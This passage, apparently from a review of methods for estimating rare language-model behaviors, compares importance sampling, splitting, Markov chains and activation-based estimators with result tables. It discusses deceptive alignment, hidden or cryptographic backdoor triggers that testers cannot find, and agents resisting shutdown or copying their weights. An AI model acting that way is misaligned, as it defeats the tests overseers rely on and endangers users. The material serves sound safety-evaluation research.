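The main measure of accuracy is the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For GPT-2 responses of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed an average of about 1,100 samples after training, while direct counting needed 92 million. For Gemma-2 responses of only 10 tokens, the averages were about 1,400 and 135 million. With the computing time for training included, Iterative Unalignment was more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting on the GPT-2 events in this range.

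The savings were much smaller for events that required several words, and training cost more than it saved when an event wasn't very rare. These are the results for three words in a fixed order on GPT-2:

| True probability | Samples, direct counting | Samples, after training | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times (a loss) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times (a loss) |
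| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the three words could come in any order, the largest saving was only a factor of 11, probably because the copy had to cover every order. Real misbehavior can be worded in many ways, so it probably resembles these events more than the single-word ones.

The study's estimates of very small probabilities are also rough. With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's single-word events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low. The usual measure, average squared error, made these estimates look like the best results, because an underestimate can be off by at most 100% while an overestimate can be off by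 any amount. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in factors of ten and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, because the true values are known precisely. But testers wouldn't need the method for single words, since reading token probabilities from ordinary responses works better. For events whose probabilities can't be read this way, accurate estimates depend on a good search signal. The errors grew when Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce one word and used it to estimate events that also involved other words.

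### Splitting partial responses

Splitting avoids the need for an altered model. Suppose a behavior requires four steps, and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened, so that the whole behavior occurs once in 10,000 responses. A tester starts 1,000 responses and pauses them at the point where the first step would occur. About 100 have taken it. The tester discards the rest, makes ten copies of each of the 100 and lets the model continue them. After four stages, the estimate is the product of the observed shares:

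0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If the stages are equally long, this method takes as many tokens as 1,000 full responses. Under ideal conditions, its error is about 19%, while a direct count would need about 280,000 responses to be as accurate. But real responses seldom have such clear stages, and copies of the same partial response begin with the same text, so they provide less information than independent responses.

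*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version from molecular simulation that doesn't require distinct steps. This method pauses all responses at regular intervals, groups them by how promising they look, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each response carries a share of the total probability, and when a response is copied, its share is divided among the copies.

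For example, 1,000 partial responses start with a share of 0.001 each. At the first pause, 990 look ordinary and ten look promising. The method then runs 500 continuations from each group, so each ordinary continuation has a share of 0.00198 and each promising one has a share of 0.00002. If 50 of the promising continuations end in the behavior and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001.

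Every token comes from the original model, so calculating the shares never requires multiplying token ratios together. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped. Their preferred version first groups responses by the model's internal activity, while the text still reveals little, and later by the judge's score for the text so far.

### Unbiased, but usually zero

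Liu and colleagues compared versions of their method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. For one prompt, a direct count of about a million responses gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run. The first row below follows from the binomial formula, and the others are their results. All estimates and spreads are per 100,000 responses:

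| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Splitting, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Splitting, internal activity, then judge's score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| Steered proposal model, after Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |

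With random groups, the method is provably unbiased, but a single run will most likely return zero. The few nonzero runs must therefore average about eleven times the true probability. Direct counting has a milder version of the same problem. Knowing that a method is unbiased is thus of little use without also knowing the spread between runs and the share of runs that returned zero.

The best version was about twice as efficient as direct counting, as usually measured by the variance of the estimates, but its standard deviation was still larger than the probability itself. The steered proposal model had a higher variance than direct counting would have had. But it gave an estimate of zero far less often, so a tester with time for only one run might still prefer it. Liu and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better.

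The paper also reports the error of each average relative to the direct count, which is only 1% for one version of splitting. The data can't support such a small figure. The direct count contained only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%, and the average over the paper's 40 runs is also uncertain by about a quarter.

A second test used StrongREJECT requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and only five runs. For one request about illegal goods, the reference value was 0.25%, while the preferred version of splitting gave 0.31% and the steered proposal model gave 0.57%. For two other requests, with reference values of 2.6% and 3.8%, splitting gave 2.2% and 3.2%. These estimates varied between runs at least as much as direct counts from the same number of samples would have, so splitting offered no clear benefit for behaviors this common.

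Splitting has a more convincing advantage when the definition of the behavior changes after the test. Liu and colleagues used each method to estimate the rate of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same responses. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The three versions of splitting that used internal activity gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5, but the steered proposal model gave only 12.1 because it had concentrated on highly toxic stories. This matters for safety tests because developers often revise what counts as harmful.

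### Rewriting whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow another method from physics and chemistry. They start from a complete response and change it gradually in a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. At each step, the method cuts the current response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The process favors responses with a high score s by aiming for the distribution

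p_b(x) = e^(b·s(x)) p(x) / Z(b)

where b is the strength of the bias and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the tested model writes the new ending and the length stays the same, the chain always accepts a higher score and accepts a lower one with probability e^(−b × drop). With b = 0.5, it accepts a drop of 2 in the score 37% of the time.

Dorman and colleagues run chains at several strengths and use the overlap between them to estimate each Z(b) and recover the original probabilities. p(x) cancels in this calculation, so the weights depend only on the score and don't compound over tokens. However, successive responses in a chain are similar, and the chain may never reach an unusual kind of response.

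They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a still smaller story model, writes text that is very hard to read or text to which it assigns an extremely high or low probability. They chose these questions because answering them takes no special knowledge of AI safety. In the framework, the score that guides the chain can differ from the behavior being measured, but in this study they are the same.

Yang and colleagues object that nobody has independent reference values for the rarest of these scores. They therefore ran the Markov chain method on five of their own single-word events, with 128,000 responses per estimate and somewhat more computing time than their own method used. These are the results per million responses:

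| True value | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 619 | 600 |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.78 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 0.118 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 0.0144 | 0.0129 | 0 |

When the target word's probability was below about 1 in 100,000, the chains never produced it. Yang and colleagues think changing only the ending of a response makes it hard to find isolated kinds of rare responses. They also warn that chains can pass the standard convergence check and still miss the event completely.

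However, their comparison doesn't show that the method must fail. They used the same untuned range of bias strengths for every event, and the bias had little effect. The most common word appeared in about 1,040 of every million sampled responses, only 1.7 times its normal rate. With a bias this weak, it is unsurprising that the three rarest words never appeared, and a stronger bias might have produced some of them.

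### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Examples of the behavior | Other signal | Rarest event checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Yes | None beyond a yes-or-no judge | About 1 in 10,000, with a weak reference |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | No | A search signal that training can increase | About 1 in a billion |
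| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activity for the best version | No | A graded score for partial responses | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue a partial response | No | A graded score for whole responses | About 1 in 90,000, in the test by Yang and colleagues |

An outside tester who can't obtain a model's weights can use only the last two methods, and only if the developer allows the model to continue a partial response. Splitting would then have to use the judge's score alone, which performed worse in the story test.

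The need for examples is a serious problem for behaviors that a model has never shown. For sycophancy, Angell and colleagues instructed the model to be sycophantic and used those responses as examples. A tester could similarly get examples of shutdown resistance by telling a model to resist. But a model might resist differently when instructed than when unprompted. A proposal model built from such examples could miss unprompted resistance, and the estimate would then usually be too low.

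A graded score is also harder to define for power-seeking than for toxicity. A story can be slightly toxic, but an agent that will later copy its weights may do nothing suspicious for most of its run. A method that scores only obvious signs would discard that run early.

### Long agent runs

None of the four studies measured power-seeking, self-reference or a long agent run. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and Yang and colleagues tested responses of at most 50 tokens. The other two studies used short stories, and one of them also used harmful requests.

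In principle, importance sampling extends to agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which the weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the model's turns. A simulated user's replies cancel out because they have the same probability whichever model is talking, and the same would be true of the results of an agent's tool calls. But over 20,000 tokens, the weight stays within a factor of 100 only if the typical ratio per token is within about 0.02% of 1. A proposal model would therefore have to match the original almost everywhere and differ only at a few decisive moments, which the tester would have to identify beforehand.

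Splitting may suit agents better, because an agent's log often shows clear steps. To copy its weights, an agent has to find them, gain access to an outside server and start the transfer. A tester could save the whole environment after each step and continue from there many times, much as Anthropic did when it restarted its models partway through recorded incidents. The tester would have to duplicate every file and server the agent had changed, and would miss agents that took a route the tester hadn't thought of.

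The hardest problem may be the lack of known probabilities to check estimates against. Yang and colleagues could check theirs only because they chose events whose probabilities they could calculate another way, and they call for realistic tests with equally reliable reference values. Until such tests exist, a tester could try a method on an agent behavior that occurs in about 1% of runs, where counting directly over 10,000 runs gives a relative error of about 10%. Failing this test would be a good reason not to use the method, though passing it would not prove that the method works for behaviors that occur once in a million runs.

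## Estimating rare inputs and hidden triggers

At temperature 0, a model gives the same response every time it receives the same query, so sampling a query more than once reveals nothing new. Each query's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and a behavior is rare only because few queries cause it. A tester therefore has to estimate what share of queries cause the behavior, possibly without finding any that do.

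### A random input and a target token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduce the problem to its simplest form. The tester picks a source of random inputs, D, and a target token, t, and estimates

P = the probability that t is the model's top-ranked next token, for an input drawn from D

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, used eight sources of input text. Each produced strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token sampled independently. One produced random English words, another produced pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and a third produced capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:".

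The tests used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. Reference probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and input source. The tests then used up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 inputs, so few that a direct count would usually find no cases of even the most common of these tokens.

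### Two ways to search the inputs

Two of the paper's methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of responses, sampling from an altered input distribution in which the target token gets the highest score more often. They build this distribution using the gradient of the target token's raw score, which estimates how much the score would change if one input token replaced another.

The independent-token method adjusts each position in the input separately:

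qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

Here pᵢ(xᵢ) is the original probability of token xᵢ at position i, sᵢ(xᵢ) is its average gradient score, and T controls how strongly the method favors tokens with high scores. The gradient scores depend on which inputs the method samples, so it samples 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the scores after each batch. The method can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. For example, if the target's score rises only when the last two input tokens match, no single token looks important.

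The random-walk method uses the target's actual raw score on the whole input, M(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/T)

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method starts from a random input and changes one token at a time. It uses the gradient to suggest replacements and a standard rule to accept or reject them. Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain works similarly but rewrites responses instead of inputs.

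Both methods return zero unless they find an input on which the target token ranks highest. Wu and Hilton point out that red-teamers face a similar search when they look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Any red-teaming method can serve as an estimator if the tester can calculate the importance-sampling weights.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, doesn't need to find such an input. It runs n random inputs and records the model's activity just before the final step, where the model turns 512 numbers into a raw score for each token. After rescaling these vectors, it splits each one into two parts. Part a lies along a single direction, which points to the nearest vector that would make the target token win. Part b is everything else. QLD then combines every a with every b:

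estimate of P = (number of pairs for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes t the top token) / n²

The 65,536 inputs form about 4.3 billion pairs. QLD sorts the values of a so it can count the successful pairs without checking every pair.

Suppose the target wins only when a is unusually high and b is unusually favorable. Each happens once in 10,000 inputs, independently of the other, so both happen together once in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not include such a case, but it will contain about six or seven inputs with a high a and six or seven with a favorable b. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 succeed. This is 1 in 100 million, which matches the true probability.

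The estimate depends on a and b being independent. The rescaling makes them uncorrelated, but their extreme values can still be related. If the same inputs produced both the high a and the favorable b, the true probability would be 1 in 10,000. If the two never occurred together, it would be zero. QLD would estimate 1 in 100 million in both cases.

QLD also saves the most inputs when a and b contribute equally. Wu and Hilton give formulas for idealized cases in which both follow a bell curve. By these formulas, estimating the probability of a 1-in-100-million event takes about 10,000 inputs if a and b contribute equally and about 28,000 if b contributes twice as much as a. If only a contributes, it takes 100 million, as many as direct counting.

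### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton compared these methods with two simple alternatives. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's raw score and the highest raw score. The other gives the same answer for every token from a source, which is about as informative as a direct count that finds nothing. The table converts their average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which an estimate was typically wrong:

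| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent-token search | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Random-walk search | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Searching the inputs worked best. The random walk did better than the independent-token method on the largest model, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. The Alignment Research Center writes in its account of the study that more advanced sampling methods, which it didn't try, might have done even better. QLD improved with many more inputs, but only up to a point, and it remained worse than the search methods, so its main weakness is the independence assumption rather than a shortage of samples.

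Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates before computing these results. Many estimates were zero, which would have counted as an infinite error on their main measure, so they fitted a curve that converted each method's outputs into better estimates, using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Testers could not make this correction in practice, because the true probabilities of a real model's rare behaviors are what they are trying to estimate.

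Wu and Hilton remain more interested in methods like QLD, even though importance sampling outperformed it. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to training on the bad inputs the search has found, which developers already do. Training against a QLD estimate might also reduce failures that no search has found.

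### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and sources without the correction. The search methods did much worse. For the rarest tokens, they often found no successful input, so they returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

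Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the model's internal activity:

1. Run 65,536 random inputs and fit a probability distribution to the activity near the model's output.
2. Start with 2,000 activity vectors, and score each by the target's margin, which is its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other token.
3. Keep the 40% with the best margins and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
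4. Move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the cutoff and favoring moves that are plausible under the fitted distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the target token wins, then multiply together the shares kept in each round.

Reaching a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The method doesn't need to find an actual input, so it can work where a search fails. However, some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

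It also depends heavily on the fitted distribution, which treats the coordinates of each vector as independent. Parulekar and Liu tested several distributions on 12 tokens from a source of random hexadecimal strings. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Only one estimate was that far off with their usual distribution, which makes extreme values more common, and none were with a distribution that had an even heavier tail.

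Running the method again would not have revealed these errors. Across five runs per token, the estimates typically varied by no more than about 25%, but the errors typically varied between tokens by a factor of 5 for some combinations of source and model and more than 1,000 for others. Parulekar and Liu deliberately included some tokens on which the method had done badly, so these figures may overstate the usual error. Even so, a tester can't take agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy.

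### When underestimates cost more

Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu introduce a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At one setting, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. At another, the low estimate costs nearly five times as much, and one that is 1,000 times too low costs about 170 times as much as one that is 1,000 times too high. The average losses were as follows (lower is better, and losses in different halves of the table aren't comparable):

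| Penalty and model | Activation splitting | QLD | Independent-token search | Random-walk search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| Equal, 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| Equal, 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| Higher for underestimates, 1 layer | 670 | 8 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| Higher for underestimates, 2 layers | 20,500 | 2,017 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| Higher for underestimates, 4 layers | 4,547 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

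When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, activation splitting has the lowest losses, though only barely on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lowest losses because it mostly overestimates. The exact losses of the search methods mean little, since they depend on the penalty that Parulekar and Liu chose for an estimate of zero.

An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may lead to an unnecessary investigation. QLD's estimates were too high on these models only because its independence assumption happened to fail in that direction. On another model, it could produce underestimates. A tester who wants to be cautious would do better to add an explicit safety margin to the most accurate estimate available.

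The advantage of activation splitting is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a probability of 1 in a billion, the reference value is based on only about four cases, so its standard error is 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison excluding tokens with fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 cases. With equal penalties, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. It still beat QLD on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 cases, which have probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million. Splitting is also far slower. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

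All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, compared with 64 in the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for introspection. The inputs were random strings, and the rare behavior was a single token, which a developer could block with a filter. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about involve long responses or actions in the world.

### Searching for natural prompts

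Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looks for realistic prompts that cause a specified behavior, since users don't type random strings. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how the lab trains an investigator model to find these prompts. The investigator writes a prompt, the tested model responds, and a judge scores the response against a written description of the behavior. Reinforcement learning then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts that lead to high-scoring responses.

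For a rare behavior, almost every response scores zero, so the investigator can't tell which of its failed prompts came closest to eliciting it. Transluce's solution is the propensity bound. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

A bound of this kind follows from importance sampling and Jensen's inequality. With p for the tested model, q for the proposal model and a judge's score h between 0 and 1, the tested model's average score on prompt x, over its possible responses y, is

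S(x) = average, over responses from q, of [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] × h(x, y)

Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms therefore gives

log S(x) ≥ average, over responses from q, of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + log h(x, y)]

The right-hand side is the bound. For example, suppose every response from the proposal model fully shows the behavior, and the weight p/q is 0.0009 for half of them and 0.0001 for the other half. The true average score is then 0.0005, while the bound is 0.0003. The bound would be exact if all the weights were equal.

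The investigator can learn from this number even if the tested model never shows the behavior in ordinary sampling. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of the behavior from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. A hundred responses to either prompt would most likely contain no cases, but the bound would rise by about 2.3 if its gap from the true value stayed the same. Averaging logarithms also prevents a few huge weights from dominating the result.

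A high bound is evidence of danger. A poor proposal model can also lower the bound, so a low bound is not evidence of safety. If even one response scores zero, the bound is minus infinity, so every response from the proposal model must show the behavior at least slightly.

In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote a prompt in the voice of an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model recommended self-injury. The judge can work from any written description, so a tester could also use the method to look for prompts that lead a model to resist shutdown.

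Schwettmann notes that finding such prompts doesn't show how likely these situations are in real use. Suppose one kind of prompt causes a behavior half the time but makes up 1 in 10 billion queries, while another causes it once in 1,000 responses but makes up 1 in 1,000 queries. In a billion queries, the first would lead to 0.05 cases on average and the second to 1,000, yet an investigator that maximizes the bound would select the first. To estimate how often a behavior occurs, testers also need to know how common each kind of prompt is. Transluce suggests measuring behaviors on real user data where it is available, and is building simulated users for comparing models.

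### Triggers that testers never produce

Some inputs may be impossible to find with any of these searches. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern. About one in a million random inputs matches, so testers would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With a 40-bit pattern, they would need over 3 trillion.

Smarter searches help only if a partial match has some effect on the model. If 19 correct bits produce the same activity as none, the gradient doesn't point toward the trigger, and the investigator's bound doesn't rise as its prompts get closer.

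The trigger may also be missing from the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test input suggests an earlier year, testing more of them can't reveal the problem. The main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful goals behaves well whenever it suspects that it is in training or being tested.

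Wu and Hilton suggest using a source of inputs broad enough to give every possible real-world input a nonzero probability. Any model with a trigger would have a behavior rate above zero over that source. But estimating that rate could require methods that work at probabilities far below 1 in a billion. The definition of the behavior would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident.

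### Estimating without finding the trigger

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that studying a model's internal structure might reveal a risk without an example of the bad behavior. Suppose a detector counts an action as catastrophic only if it scores too high on each of 20 measures. If researchers could find the internal feature responsible for each high score, and each feature was active on 1% of inputs, they could assume independence and estimate the probability of all 20 occurring together as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

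The same reasoning would work for the 20-bit trigger. If the model's weights showed that it checks 20 bits, each of which matches half the time, researchers could calculate a probability of about 1 in a million without seeing a match. QLD could not do this if partial matches had no effect on activity near the output, because it can only recombine activity it has already sampled.

The center's basic proposal is to follow the whole distribution of inputs through the model. The method describes the activity at one layer by its averages and correlations, uses the weights to calculate the same description for the next layer, and repeats this through the model to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output.

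An estimate of a model's probability of causing a catastrophe might distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one even if it was wrong by a factor of 1,000. A deceptive model may occasionally mistake a test for real use, and would then deliberately do something catastrophic. The probability of this would be tiny, but still far higher than the probability that a harmless model would carry out a complex catastrophic plan by accident.

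However, the center considers its layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the model computed each value. Suppose the first layer takes an input x and calculates h(x), a value of 0 or 1 that looks like a coin flip. The second layer calculates h(x) again and checks whether the two values match. The true probability of a match is 1, but a method that keeps only the probability of each value estimates 0.5. If catastrophic behavior depended on such a comparison, the estimate could be badly wrong.

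The approach has had little practical success so far. The center said in the same essay that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* describes a 2025 shift to a more concrete goal, understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The center's *Competing with sampling* proposes an algorithm that would calculate the probability from an explanation of the network's structure. That explanation could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people. For networks in general, though, the center hopes only to match sampling. An algorithm that only matched sampling would miss the same hidden triggers, so any advantage would have to come from structure specific to particular networks.

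Parulekar and Liu describe a more encouraging result by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026), who estimated the outputs of wide networks with random weights without sampling. Their method could outperform sampling, including on some rare events. But these networks were untrained, so the result doesn't show that the method could find a trigger a model had learned.

### Triggers that nobody can detect

The center acknowledges that estimating these probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

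One of its examples applies this to backdoors, triggers that someone plants in a model on purpose. Two models each behave catastrophically when the input satisfies a long list of logical conditions. No input satisfies the first model's whole list, while exactly one of N possible inputs satisfies the second's. The center thinks it is likely that, for suitable lists, nobody could efficiently tell which model is which, even after reading every condition. If a given model is equally likely to be either one, a reasonable estimate of its probability of behaving catastrophically on a random input is 1/(2N). This estimate is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the safe model from the dangerous one.

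Even if a model is correctly estimated to be very unlikely to misbehave on random inputs, an attacker may be able to make it misbehave. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits, to show that estimation can succeed where search fails. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 10^77. Now suppose a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 value of its input matches a stored string. The estimate of 1 in 10^77 would be right for random inputs, but an attacker who knew a matching input could trigger the behavior at will.

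The center replies that estimators don't have to solve the problem for every possible network. If a trained model has a trigger, the training process must have used some information to produce it. An estimator that started by treating the network as random and updated alongside training might use the same information. This could help a developer whose own training had accidentally produced a deceptive model. It would help much less with a model from someone else, who could plant a backdoor and keep the training records secret.

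The center also concedes that a model might wait for an input that testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve. To detect this, the estimator would need as much information as the model has about which inputs it will eventually receive, and the center doesn't yet have a method for that.

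## Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the failure. They then use the largest of these probabilities to calculate how much higher the highest values would be with 100 or 1,000 times as many queries. Unlike searching for a trigger, this method doesn't require producing an example of the failure. It assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

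### The largest of many

Engineers face a similar problem when they design a dam for the worst flood in 1,000 years but have only 100 years of records. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve, and the theory's central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is a rough equivalent for maximums. If the distribution of the largest of n independent measurements, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers quantities with very heavy tails, such as personal wealth, and the Weibull family covers many quantities with a fixed upper limit. The Gumbel family lies between them and includes quantities that follow a bell curve.

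For distributions in the Gumbel family, each fixed increase in the level divides the share of cases above it by roughly the same factor, once the level is far enough into the tail. If floods exceed five meters in one year in 100 and six meters in one year in 1,000, they should exceed seven meters in about one year in 10,000. A plot of the logarithm of the share against the level is then close to a straight line, which engineers can extend beyond their records.

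The theorem doesn't determine which family a quantity belongs to, or how far into the tail the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family and support the choice with an analogy. A model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computation used in training, and trying more queries is a little like training for longer, since both push a probability upward. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel family, but the case for that assumption depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

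### A line through the ten riskiest queries

A line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of −1.93, −1.53, 0.37 and 4.60. The score has no upper or lower limit, so every forecast converts back into a valid probability. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel-tail method assumes that for high scores

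log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a < 0

The fit works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m test queries and convert it into a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. Assign each one a value of S. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the original paper's chart that the i-th highest gets i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 counts as a score that one query in 1,001 exceeds.
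4. Find a and b by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error in log S.

The forecast for n queries is the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). The preprint by Jones and colleagues prints the last step with log n − b. This must be a slip, because that formula gives a line that misses the points used to fit it, and Schwarzer and Niekum's version has the plus sign. Substituting Q into the probability also gives

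−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have one of at least 0.01. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third per tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 3.07 for the top 0.01% and 2.05 for the top 0.001%. The last value corresponds to a probability of about 0.13. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should therefore expect at least one query with about a one-in-eight chance of producing the behavior, although no query in the test had more than about a one-in-100 chance.

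For comparison, the last column of this table assumes that the scores follow a bell curve through the same two measured points:

| Share of queries | −log p on the line | Probability, straight line | Probability, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
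| 1 in a million | 1.36 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The bell curve also belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail keeps bending slightly, so a line fitted at 1 in 1,000 gradually drifts away from it. A good forecast therefore requires a distribution that is in the right family and whose tail stays nearly straight out to the size of the deployment.

Even a perfect line can't predict the worst query's probability exactly, because chance determines which queries arrive. If the straight-line column were exactly right, the highest probability among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.08 and 0.30 in nine deployments out of ten.

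### Three quantities from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. They forecast it as the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds.

Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Forecasting it means running the calculation backward to find the n at which the line reaches the threshold. In the worked example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 1 in 47 million queries. Unlike the behavior rate, behavior frequency excludes queries below the threshold, such as a query with a probability of 0.3 when the threshold is 0.5.

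Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one case when the model gives one response to each of n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior. One way to forecast it is to draw n random probabilities, using measured values for most queries and a line fitted to the test results for queries too rare to appear in the test. Aggregate risk can be high even when every query is unlikely to produce the behavior. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001, but the chance of at least one case is 63%.

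### Power-seeking on multiple-choice questions

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tested the method on misaligned actions. They imagined a developer who adapts one model to many jobs with different system prompts, a few of which might happen to make it more inclined to seek power. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, about 35 for each combination of 21 fields of work (such as sales and medicine), 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples.

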